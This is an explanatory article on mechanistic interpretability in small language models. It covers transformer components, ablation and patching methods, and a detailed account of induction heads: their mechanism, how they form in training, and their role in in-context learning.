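# Four early circuit case studies in small language models

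## What a circuit is and how one is found

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that carries out one particular behaviour. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained network's internal numbers to work out what procedure it follows. Between 2021 and 2023, four studies traced circuits in small language models, programs that predict the next piece of text. The tasks were deliberately narrow: continuing a sequence that has already appeared once; completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary"; following "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with two digits above 32; and filling in argument names in a Python function's documentation. The models learned these abilities in training rather than from code written for them, and training adjusts millions of numerical weights without recording what each is for.

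### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that two of the four studies use, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and splits "1732" into "17" and "32". The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. It keeps one vector per position, and every later part of the model reads from that vector and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each vector is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones.

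Each layer of a standard transformer contains a set of attention heads followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

An MLP layer processes each position separately, so it can use information about an earlier word only if an attention head has already copied that information to the current position. The layer multiplies the residual stream by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to get the activations of its neurons, and multiplies those by a second matrix to get the vector that it adds back to the residual stream. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

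After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix, W_U. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little by itself. Circuit studies therefore tend to report the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. If the logit for "Mary" is 2 higher than the logit for "John", the model gives "Mary" about 7.4 (e²) times the probability of "John".

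Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out a consequence on which much of the later work depends. The residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so the logits are a sum too:

logits = (token embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs) × W_U

Each head and each MLP layer thus makes its own direct contribution to the score of "Mary". Layer normalisation complicates this because it rescales the input to each part and to the unembedding. Researchers usually treat the scale as a constant, which makes the sum an approximation.

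### Attention heads and composition

Heads move information between positions. At the last word, "to", in the sentence about Mary and John, a head multiplies the residual stream by one matrix to get a query. It multiplies the residual stream at each position so far by another matrix to get a key for that position. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. These weights are the attention pattern, and researchers say the head attends to "Mary" when much of the weight is on that word. The head then computes a value vector for each position, takes the weighted average of these vectors, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at "to".

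That makes four matrices, but Elhage and colleagues point out that they only ever act in pairs. The query and key matrices combine into one matrix, W_QK, and the value and output matrices into another, W_OV. If x_j is the residual stream at position j and a_ij is the weight that position i puts on position j, then

output at i = Σ_j a_ij · x_j · W_OV

and the weights a_ij come from applying softmax to x_i · W_QK · x_jᵀ, divided by the square root of the head's internal width. The QK circuit determines where the head attends. The OV circuit determines what it writes once it has attended there. (The word "circuit" in these two names just means a product of matrices inside one head.)

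The separation between the QK and OV circuits limits what a head can compute, as Elhage and colleagues found in one-layer models. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit matches "in" and "at" with the earlier "keep", and the OV circuit promotes both "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep", regardless of the preposition.

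Heads in different layers can also work in series, because a later head reads a residual stream that already contains the output of earlier ones. The name for this is composition, and it has three forms according to where the earlier output enters:

- In Q-composition it enters the later head's query, and so changes which earlier positions match the current one. The circuit for Mary and John relies on this to steer the heads that copy the name.
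- In K-composition it enters the keys, and so changes which queries an earlier position will match. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, depend on it.
- In V-composition it enters the values. The attention pattern stays as it was and the content that the head copies changes.

Two heads joined by V-composition act as a single "virtual" head, whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. Q- and K-composition do not reduce to a single head, because the earlier head changes the later head's attention pattern. To look for any of the three forms in the model's weights, one can multiply the earlier head's OV matrix by the relevant matrix of the later head and compare the size of the product with the sizes of the factors. A large ratio suggests that the later head reads what the earlier one writes, but the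 weights alone do not show whether the model uses the connection on a given text.

### Two meanings of "circuit"

The term "circuit" came to language models from research on vision. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and defined a circuit as a set of features together with the weighted connections between them. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's neuron activations, ideally one that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a curve at a certain angle. Often a single neuron could serve as the feature, but some neurons respond to several different things, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

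The language-model studies used bigger units. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study of the Mary and John task, Wang, Variengien and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are its parts and whose edges are the interactions between them. They define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, and note that this is coarser than the definition in *Zoom In*. In the case studies, the nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. GPT-2 small has only 156 of these, which makes a search feasible. However, a list of heads shows only where a behaviour is computed. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) strictly separates finding which parts matter for a behaviour from finding what those parts compute. It also treats the choice of dataset as part of the definition of the behaviour, because a part may do different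 things on different kinds of text.

Researchers are also loose about how small a circuit must be. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), the study of year spans, defines a circuit as a minimal subgraph that suffices for the task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest one.

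In 2025 researchers at Anthropic returned to features with a method called attribution graphs. They train a substitute for the MLP layers, with units that are easier to interpret than neurons, and use these units as the features. An attribution graph maps how the features influence one another and, finally, the output. It is more detailed than a list of attention heads, but it covers only one prompt.

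The four case studies belong to the earlier, coarser approach.

| Date | Model | Task | Parts that do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Two-layer transformer without MLP layers | Continue a repeated sequence | Attention heads in two layers |
| November 2022 | GPT-2 small | Name the indirect object ("Mary") | Attention heads, 26 of them |
| Early 2023 | Four-layer transformer without MLP layers | Fill in argument names in Python docstrings | Attention heads |
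| May 2023 | GPT-2 small | Complete a span of years | MLP layers, supplied by attention heads |

### Reading outputs and removing parts

The easiest way to look for a circuit is to examine the model's activations without changing them. Because the logits are a sum of contributions from the model's components, multiplying a single head's output by the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John" gives the amount that head adds to the logit difference. The logit lens, which Elhage and colleagues credit to the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist, applies the same method to the residual stream. It applies the unembedding matrix partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers, to show which tokens have the highest logits at that stage. Hanna and colleagues applied the lens to the outputs of individual heads and MLP layers to find out which years each one promotes.

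The lens can miss information that only a later head uses, such as the position of a repeated name, because that information need not resemble any word when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. A readable output also does not prove that the model relies on it. To test that, a researcher has to intervene. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing a part's contribution and measuring how the logit difference changes.

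Zero ablation removes a part by replacing its output with zeros, but this can remove more than the information the part carries. For example, a head might write roughly the same large vector on every text, with small variations that carry the information. Later parts will have adapted to the constant vector, and zeroing the head removes that constant along with the information. Wang and colleagues give this as a likely reason why zero ablation produced noisy results in their work.

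Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces the output of a part of the model with that part's average output over a set of reference texts. Averaging removes whatever varies across the texts but keeps whatever they share, so the choice of texts matters. Every sentence in the Mary and John task repeats one of the names, so an average over these sentences would still carry the information that some name occurs twice, which the circuit uses. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They also averaged separately within each sentence template, so that subjects lined up with subjects and verbs with verbs.

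Resampling ablation replaces a part's output with its output on a single other input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) takes up the argument from earlier work that zeros and means both push the model away from any state that real text could produce, since the average of many vectors may resemble none of them. Resampling at least inserts an output that the part does produce. Unlike the other two methods, it also brings in information from the other input. In the year-span study, the replacement text has the start year 1701 in place of, say, 1732. A part that normally promotes years after 32 now promotes years after 01, so it favours some wrong answers. Performance can therefore drop more than it would if the part were silenced, and results from different kinds of ablation are comparable only after allowing for this.

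### Activation patching and its direction

Activation patching is a form of resampling in which the two inputs differ in one chosen respect, which makes the results much more informative. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one part's output with the saved one, and checks how far the scores have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every part shows where in the model the landmark matters. If the other prompt were an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same procedure would locate where the model represents the language of the text. The procedure does not detect parts that handle what the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer should be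 a place.

The prompt that produces the behaviour is called clean, and the altered one is called corrupted. Patching can be done in either direction. Noising inserts corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether a part is necessary. Denoising inserts clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether a part is enough to restore the behaviour. The two don't give mirror-image results. Heimersheim, who also co-wrote the docstring study, and Nanda explain why with two imaginary circuits in which parts A and B feed a third part, C.

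Suppose C acts as an AND gate and works only if A and B both supply the right signal. Corrupting either A or B in the clean run breaks the output, so noising finds both. Restoring only one of them in the corrupted run has no effect, because the other is still corrupted. Denoising one part at a time would therefore find only C.

Now suppose that either signal is enough, as in an OR gate. Corrupting only A in the clean run has no effect because B is still intact, and the same holds for corrupting only B, so a researcher who relied on noising would conclude that neither part matters. Restoring either one in the corrupted run repairs the output, so here denoising finds both.

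Both structures occur in real models. A head that depends on an earlier head behaves like an AND gate, and a backup head, which takes over when another head stops working, behaves roughly like an OR gate. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore proposes combining the two directions to recover complete gates.

Denoising can also hide the contribution of earlier parts. A late part's clean output already reflects the clean state of everything before it, so restoring that part alone can recover the answer even when half a dozen earlier parts did most of the computation.

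### Separating direct from indirect effects

In ordinary activation patching, changing the output of head A also changes every later component that uses it, so the measured effect combines A's direct contribution to the logits with its indirect effects through those components. Path patching limits the change to paths the researcher chooses.

An example with invented numbers shows what this adds. In the example model, only two heads matter, A and a later head B that reads A's output. The rest of the model always contributes 1 to the logit difference. Head A contributes 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. In the first version, B contributes twice as much as A, so the clean logit difference is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. In the second version, B compensates for A by contributing 1 minus A's contribution, so the clean logit difference is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. All the patches below insert A's corrupted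 output into the clean run.

| What the patch changes (invented numbers) | B doubles A | B makes up for A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 |
| Every route from A | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| Only the route from A to the logits | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |
| Only the route from A to B | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

In the first version, ordinary patching shows a total effect of 3, and path patching splits it into a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 2 through B. In the second version, ordinary patching shows no effect, so A would seem to do nothing. But A still has a direct effect of 1, which the indirect effect through B cancels. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here only because these imaginary heads respond in proportion to their input, which real heads do not.

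Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for the Mary and John task. They run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three random names, and store all the activations. They then rerun the original sentence with one head, the sender, set to its output from the random-name version and every other head held at its output from the original. This gives the input a chosen receiver would get if only the sender had changed. Finally, they run the original sentence again, insert that input at the receiver, and let everything after it compute as normal. The receiver can be the final logits or the query, key or value of a later head, so the same procedure measures each of the three forms of composition.

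Whether a route counts as direct depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. In the procedure just described, a route that passes through MLP layers but no other head still counts as direct. For the year-span task, that would have hidden the effects of individual MLP layers, so Hanna and colleagues made each layer a separate node. They could then patch MLP 10's input to the logits while MLP 11 still received MLP 10's normal output.

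Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the method to any set of routes. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a residual stream. Written out in full, with a separate label for each appearance of the input x, its output is

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

The four labels correspond to the routes through both layers (x₃), the second only (x₂), the first only (x₁), and neither (x₀). A hypothesis about the circuit becomes a claim about which routes matter. To test it, the researcher feeds the real input to those routes and a different input to the rest, then measures how much the output changes. If the claim is right, the output should hardly change.

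In practice, researchers search backwards from the output. Wang and colleagues first looked for heads with a large direct effect on the logits, then for heads that change the queries of those heads, then for heads that supply the values of the second group. Hanna and colleagues worked back through the MLP layers similarly. At every step a person has to judge which effects are big enough to follow and what the newly found parts are doing. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* automates the first judgement with a program that starts at the output and tests incoming connections one by one. The program has to run the model once for each connection it tests, which becomes impractical in large models. Ferrando and colleagues describe a faster gradient-based approximation that scores every connection at once from two forward passes and one backward pass.

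## How induction heads continue a repeated sequence

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and raises that token's score. Suppose a text has already mentioned "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" and "urs" appear again, an induction head raises the score of "ley". Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in 2021 in two-layer transformers without MLP layers, which were simple enough for them to work out the mechanism from the weights.

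### Why one layer is not enough

A transformer with no layers multiplies the current token's embedding by the unembedding matrix. It can at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One layer of heads adds what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C". At token B, a head attends back to A and raises the score of C. A head can produce the unwanted skip-trigram "keep … in bay" as a side effect of two useful ones.

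One-layer models already do a lot of copying. For example, " Ralph" with a space in front is often a single token, but without the space, as at the start of a paragraph, the tokenizer splits the name into "R" and "alph". A head at "R" can attend to an earlier " Ralph" and promote "alph". This works only because the head's weights link these particular tokens, even though it looks like induction.

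A one-layer model has no general way to do the same for "Dursley". The key at "ley" depends only on that token and its position, not on the "urs" before it. A head at the second "urs" can pick out "ley" only if it learned in training that "ley" is a likely next token, and it would attend just as readily to a "ley" that followed something else.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by supplying the missing information directly. They changed the architecture so that each key mixes the key at its own position with the key one position earlier, in proportions learned during training. One-layer models then became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an improvement that ordinarily appears only in models with two or more layers. Two-layer models improved sooner than usual. We would expect these results if a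 one-layer model mainly lacks a link between each token and the one before it.

### "Dursley" in two layers

In a two-layer model, a head in the first layer provides that link. For example, a text might begin with "Mr and Mrs Dursley" and later reach "Mr Durs".

1. In layer 0, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At the first "ley" it attends to "urs" and adds a vector encoding "urs" to the residual stream. That position now holds "ley" together with the information that "urs" came before it.
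2. In layer 1, the induction head at the second "urs" computes its query from the current token. It computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The key at the first "ley" therefore encodes "urs" and matches the query, while the key at the first "urs" encodes "D" and does not.
3. The induction head attends to the first "ley". Its OV circuit reads the token at that position, rather than the predecessor stored there, and raises the logit of "ley".

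The same steps apply at "ley" and at every token after it, so the head can repeat a whole passage. If the current token has not appeared before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and contributes almost nothing.

The algebra shows where the match comes from. Let t_j be the embedding of the token at position j, and P the OV matrix of the previous-token head. If that head puts all its attention on the previous token, and we ignore the other heads in layer 0, the residual stream at position j after the first layer is

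x_j = t_j + t_{j−1} · P

Substituting this into the induction head's attention score, x_i · W_QK · x_jᵀ, gives four terms:

t_i · W_QK · t_jᵀ + t_i · W_QK · Pᵀ · t_{j−1}ᵀ + t_{i−1} · P · W_QK · t_jᵀ + t_{i−1} · P · W_QK · Pᵀ · t_{j−1}ᵀ

The first term compares the current token with the token at position j, which is the only comparison a one-layer model can make. The second, the K-composition term, compares the current token with the token before position j. It is large at the first "ley" because t_i and t_{j−1} are both "urs". The last two terms also involve the token before the current one, and the basic mechanism doesn't need them. Some two-layer models develop a head that attends slightly further back than the previous token. Elhage and colleagues presume this lets induction heads match on more than one token.

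Because the rule concerns positions and matches, it should work for any tokens. Elhage and colleagues checked this with sequences of random tokens repeated three times. The model could not have learned in training which random token follows which, yet the induction heads attended to the right places. The rule also leads to predictable mistakes. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Olsson and colleagues found that as induction heads formed during training, their model got better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys" and worse at predicting "Potter", because it now predicted the "D" of "Dursley" after "Mrs".

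### Checking the mechanism in the weights

To find heads that work together, Elhage and colleagues applied the ratio of matrix sizes introduced earlier to each pair of heads in different layers. For K-composition this composition score is

‖W_QK · W_OVᵀ‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)

where W_QK belongs to the later head, W_OV belongs to the earlier one, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The scores for Q- and V-composition use the corresponding products. They then subtracted the score to be expected from random matrices of the same shape. In the published figure, the only composition that stood out was K-composition between one layer-0 head and several layer-1 heads. The layer-0 head was the previous-token head and the layer-1 heads were the induction heads.

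That figure was wrong, as the team later explained in a correction. Their software had multiplied the matrices in a different order to save computation, which preserves a product's eigenvalues but not its Frobenius norm. It accidentally measured how much each later head's query uses the same part of the residual stream that the earlier head writes to. An induction head's query should do this, so the faulty score picked out induction heads and hid other kinds of composition. In the corrected figure, the link to the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a layer-0 head that attends to the last several tokens. The mechanism still holds, but this model is more complicated than the original article suggested.

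A high composition score does not show that the induction head looks for matching tokens or copies what it finds. To test for copying, Elhage and colleagues used the embedding matrix times W_OV times the unembedding matrix. The product has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry gives how much attending to one token changes the logit of another. With 50,000 tokens it has 2.5 billion entries, so they summarised it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a weighted mixture of tokens that the matrix turns into a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to the mixture raises the logits of the same mixture, which is roughly copying. Random matrices have positive and negative eigenvalues in equal measure. In the team's one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had clearly positive eigenvalues.

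The test can mislead, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Imagine a vocabulary of two tokens and a head with this matrix (the numbers are invented):

| | Effect on logit of token 1 | Effect on logit of token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attend to token 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Attend to token 2 | 2 | −1 |

The matrix has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but attending to token 2 lowers the logit of token 2. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so positive eigenvalues guarantee that tokens raise their own logits on average, but not that every token does.

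The same test applies to matching, using the K-composition term from the attention score. All the induction heads in the two-layer model had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. The matching result may be somewhat circular, since the team first noticed these heads because of their high K-composition. But a composition score measures only the size of a product, and a large product could just as well have had negative eigenvalues.

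They also checked whether ignoring V-composition was justified. They held all the attention patterns fixed and removed every route to the output that passes through the OV circuits of two heads in turn. This had little effect on the model's loss (its average prediction error).

### A definition by behaviour

The 2021 article never stated exactly what counts as an induction head. Olsson and colleagues, an overlapping team, later admitted that it had been "a bit vague" and had used the name for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They wanted to know whether induction heads explain in-context learning, the way a model's predictions improve as it gets further into a text. For that they needed a test that would work on large models with MLP layers, where it is much harder to read a mechanism from the weights. So they defined an induction head by two things it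 does on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

- *Prefix matching.* The head attends to earlier tokens that came right after the current token, or after the last few tokens.
- *Copying.* The head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The usual measure of prefix matching is an average attention weight. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write it as follows for a sequence of n random tokens shown twice:

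score = (1/n) · Σ a_{i, i−n+1}, for i from n+1 to 2n

Here a_{i, i−n+1} is the attention from a token in the second copy to the token after its counterpart in the first. A head that always puts all its attention there scores 1. Aoyama and colleagues use 50 random tokens and measure copying separately from the head's direct effect on the logits.

A head can satisfy the definition without using the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues found. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, which adds information about each token's position to the residual stream. At the second "urs", an earlier head attends to the *first* "urs" and copies its position, say position 5. The induction head's query then shifts this by one and matches position 6, where "ley" is. This is Q-composition, and it needs no previous-token head. It produces the same attention pattern and prediction,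 so the behavioural test cannot distinguish the two mechanisms.

A high score on random tokens also doesn't show what a head does on ordinary text. In the Mary and John circuit, induction heads help identify a repeated name, and the docstring circuit contains a head that performs induction only some of the time. A study that reports induction heads in a large model has usually shown only the behaviour, not the mechanism behind it. Olsson and colleagues stated that they could not yet reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers.

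Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, studied induction heads in a 12-layer model with MLP layers and 127 million parameters. They found two previous-token heads, 1.8 and 4.9, and four induction heads. Zeroing both previous-token heads cut the prefix-matching score of induction head 5.8 from 0.70 to 0.01, as the 2021 account predicts.

The first MLP layer is also part of the circuit. Zeroing it reduced head 5.8's score to 0.03 and stopped head 1.8 from attending to the previous token. But when Fittschen and colleagues replaced the layer's output with its average, both heads kept working. They depend on the layer for a vector that is the same at every position. This model represents position by rotating queries and keys through an angle that grows with their position, so a constant query and a constant key give an attention score that depends only on the distance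 between them. A previous-token head can use this to attend exactly one step back.

Fittschen and colleagues then wrote the whole circuit by hand into a network with random weights. They used statistics measured on the trained model but copied none of its weights. Before any training, the four hand-built induction heads scored between 0.74 and 0.81. Building a working circuit is a stricter test of an explanation than ablating one, because the circuit would fail if a step were missing. However, the result covers only one small model and a circuit that matches a single token and copies the next one.

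### How the heads form

Induction heads appeared early and rather suddenly during ordinary training in every model with more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues examined. Later work has tried to explain why they form and what determines when.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived the process mathematically for a simplified case. Their model is given N pairs, each an item followed by a label, and then one of the items again, whose label it has to output. It has two layers with one head each, no MLP layers, and an output layer. Each head's output goes into a separate part of the residual stream, so different kinds of information never mix.

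The model has 28D² weights, where D is the length of the vectors for items and labels. Muşat and colleagues prove that if all the weights start at zero, training never leaves a 19-dimensional subspace, however large D is, so 19 numbers are enough to describe the whole network throughout training. The proof relies on symmetry. The items and labels are random vectors, equally likely to point in any direction, so rotating all of them leaves the training data statistically the same. The average update to the weights must therefore also stay the same under rotation, which rules out nearly every change to a weight matrix except scaling a few fixed patterns up or down.

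Only three of the 19 numbers grow large in training, and together they make an induction head:

- α makes each label attend to the item just before it. This is the previous-token head.
- β makes the final item attend to the label that came after the same item earlier. This is the matching step.
- γ makes the output layer return the label that the second head retrieved. This is the copying step.

When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, training followed almost the same course and was slightly faster. They then proved that the three always emerge in reverse order, from the output backwards. At first both heads spread their attention evenly, so the second head returns an average of everything in the context. About 1/N of that average is the right label, which is enough for γ to start growing. Once γ is in place, attending to the right label improves the prediction, but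 the second head can identify that label only from a trace of the preceding item, which the untrained first head has also diluted by a factor of about N. The signal for β is therefore of order 1/N², and β takes a time proportional to N² to emerge. α then follows quickly. The total time is quadratic in the length of the context, so doubling the number of pairs makes it about four times as long when N is large.

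The proof of the quadratic law assumes that only the three numbers can change and that all the input vectors are at right angles to one another. It also assumes that every step of training uses the whole distribution of data. Real pretraining meets none of these conditions, and the effect of context length there is different. Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on web text and found that the number of training updates before induction heads emerge follows

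updates ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences per update and C is the context length. The formula fits models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and adding model size did not improve it. Doubling the context length brings the heads about 35 per cent earlier in updates. Since each update then processes twice as many tokens, the heads arrive about 30 per cent later in tokens.

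Aoyama and colleagues' explanation for a similar conflict with another study of an artificial task fits here too. A longer context only adds distractors in the artificial task, but in natural text it also adds more tokens per update and more repeated pairs of words, which induction heads learn from. Their models never developed induction heads with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. The reliability of the repetition also matters. In text generated to have controlled statistics, no induction heads formed when a repeated token was followed by the same token as before only 10 per cent of the time, however often tokens recurred.

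Memorised associations slow the process down. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extended the earlier proof to a wider class of tasks and to data in which some pairs recur across many documents. If "Alan" is nearly always followed by "Turing", the model can store the pair in its weights, which is easier than building an induction head. Those examples then contribute almost nothing to the training signal for induction. The signal shrinks by the factor

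f_r + (1 − f_r) · f_v

where f_r is the share of rare tokens, which the model cannot memorise, and f_v is the share of cases in which a common token has an unusual successor. If both are 10 per cent, only 19 per cent of the signal remains. Repetition within a document works the other way: if the relevant pair appears three times in a long context, the signal is about three times as strong.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contribute most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training. The heads continued to develop even when the experimenters masked 95 per cent of the samples in the 100 steps around the sudden change. This suggests that the model builds the mechanism steadily from ordinary text, and that the sharp rise comes from how learning proceeds, as in the three-number model, rather than from particular documents.

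It is harder to predict which heads will form the circuit. In a model with three layers and one head in each, any of three pairs of heads could form it, and Musat and colleagues found that the starting weights determine which pair does. It is not always the pair with the largest starting weights, because the pairs help and hinder one another's formation. In the larger model of Fittschen and colleagues, the starting weights of the layers did not determine which heads became induction heads. They trained the same initial layers three times, each time with new embeddings, a new tokenizer and a new order of data, and no two runs had an induction head in the same place.

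The set of induction heads can also change after the behaviour has appeared. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three models, each with about a billion active parameters, through training. Induction heads appeared within roughly the first 2 per cent of training in all three. But only about a third of the heads that passed the test either when induction first appeared or at the end of training passed it both times. In one model, the two strongest early heads had almost completely lost the pattern by the end. Growing a model by duplicating its layers seems to preserve more of the early heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that most of the strongest induction heads in 3-billion-parameter models grown this way descend from strong early ones.

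A head can stop showing the induction attention pattern and still help the model continue repeated sequences. Some of the heads Xu tracked came to attend mostly to the first token of the text, and ablating them no longer made a difference. Others began attending to earlier copies of the current token. These no longer passed the test for induction heads, but ablating them still made the model worse at continuing repeated sequences.

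## Do induction heads explain in-context learning in large models?

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads do more than repeat text, and that they might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning is a model's ability to use what is in its prompt without any change to its weights. It lets one model translate, classify or do sums after seeing a few examples. If the claim were true, a mechanism that researchers can identify from the weights of a two-layer model would explain one of the most useful abilities of large models.

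### Two ways to measure in-context learning

Most researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning. They give the model several examples of a task and then a new case, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and count how often it gives the right answer. Olsson and colleagues used the term more broadly, for any improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They measured it as

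loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

averaged over many texts. The loss at a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it, and its unit is the nat. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the right token gets about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, taking geometric averages. Olsson and colleagues called this the in-context learning score. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, renamed it the token-loss difference, to keep it apart from few-shot accuracy.

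Olsson and colleagues preferred the token-loss difference because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks, though they acknowledged that it cannot isolate particular behaviours. Much of the later disagreement comes from their use of this measure.

### The case from 34 models

Olsson and colleagues trained small models of one to six layers, with and without MLP layers, and added a full-scale series from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In all they analysed 34 models and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They drew six lines of evidence from this work and rated how well each supports the claim that induction heads do *most* in-context learning:

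| Line of evidence | Small, no MLP layers | Small, with MLP layers | Full-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| A change of architecture shifts both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | Not tested |
| Some induction heads handle abstract patterns | – | – | Plausibility |
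| The known mechanism could generalise | Weak | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | – | – | Analogy |

In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. Olsson and colleagues called this the phase change. Over 75 per cent of the final token-loss difference appeared during it. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, did not go through this change.

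That is only a correlation. A more direct test comes from the models with mixed keys described earlier, which Olsson and colleagues call "smeared key" models. Each head in them replaces its key at position j with

σ(α) · k_j + (1 − σ(α)) · k_{j−1}

where α is a number that the head learns and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. If induction heads were one of several major causes, part of the improvement in in-context learning should have come early and the rest at the usual time. Instead the whole phase change appeared in one-layer models and came sooner in two-layer ones. Olsson and colleagues tried this only with one and two layers. It shows that induction is enough to produce the jump in a tiny model, but a large model might have other ways to get there.

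The ablations are the strongest evidence. In small models without MLP layers, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference. This conclusion is fairly safe because the logits in these models are the sum of the heads' outputs and a term that depends only on the current token, so anything the model learns from earlier text has to come through the heads. The conclusion is less safe for models with MLP layers, because an MLP layer may combine the outputs of two heads, or removing a head may disrupt neurons that never used the information it carried.

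Oddly, removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues think this is because some tokens are predictable both from general knowledge and from the context. A model that has lost some of its general knowledge would then gain more from the context and score higher.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations of the full-scale models, so the best evidence is missing for the models that the claim is mainly about. The number of heads grows roughly as N^0.33, where N is the number of parameters, and the compute for each ablation grows as N, so ablating every head separately takes compute that grows as about N^1.33. The 13-billion-parameter model would need some 10,000 times as much compute as the 13-million-parameter one.

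For large models, Olsson and colleagues offered examples instead. They found heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that pass the test on repeated random tokens and also do more abstract matching. One of them helps with translation. As the model reads the French version of an English sentence, the head attends to the English word whose translation comes next. Another works on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the digit depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65 per cent of this head's attention goes to earlier lines of the same type. They describe such heads as matching and copying things that are similar rather than identical. These few hand-picked heads show that in-context learning can work this way in a large model, but not how much of it does.

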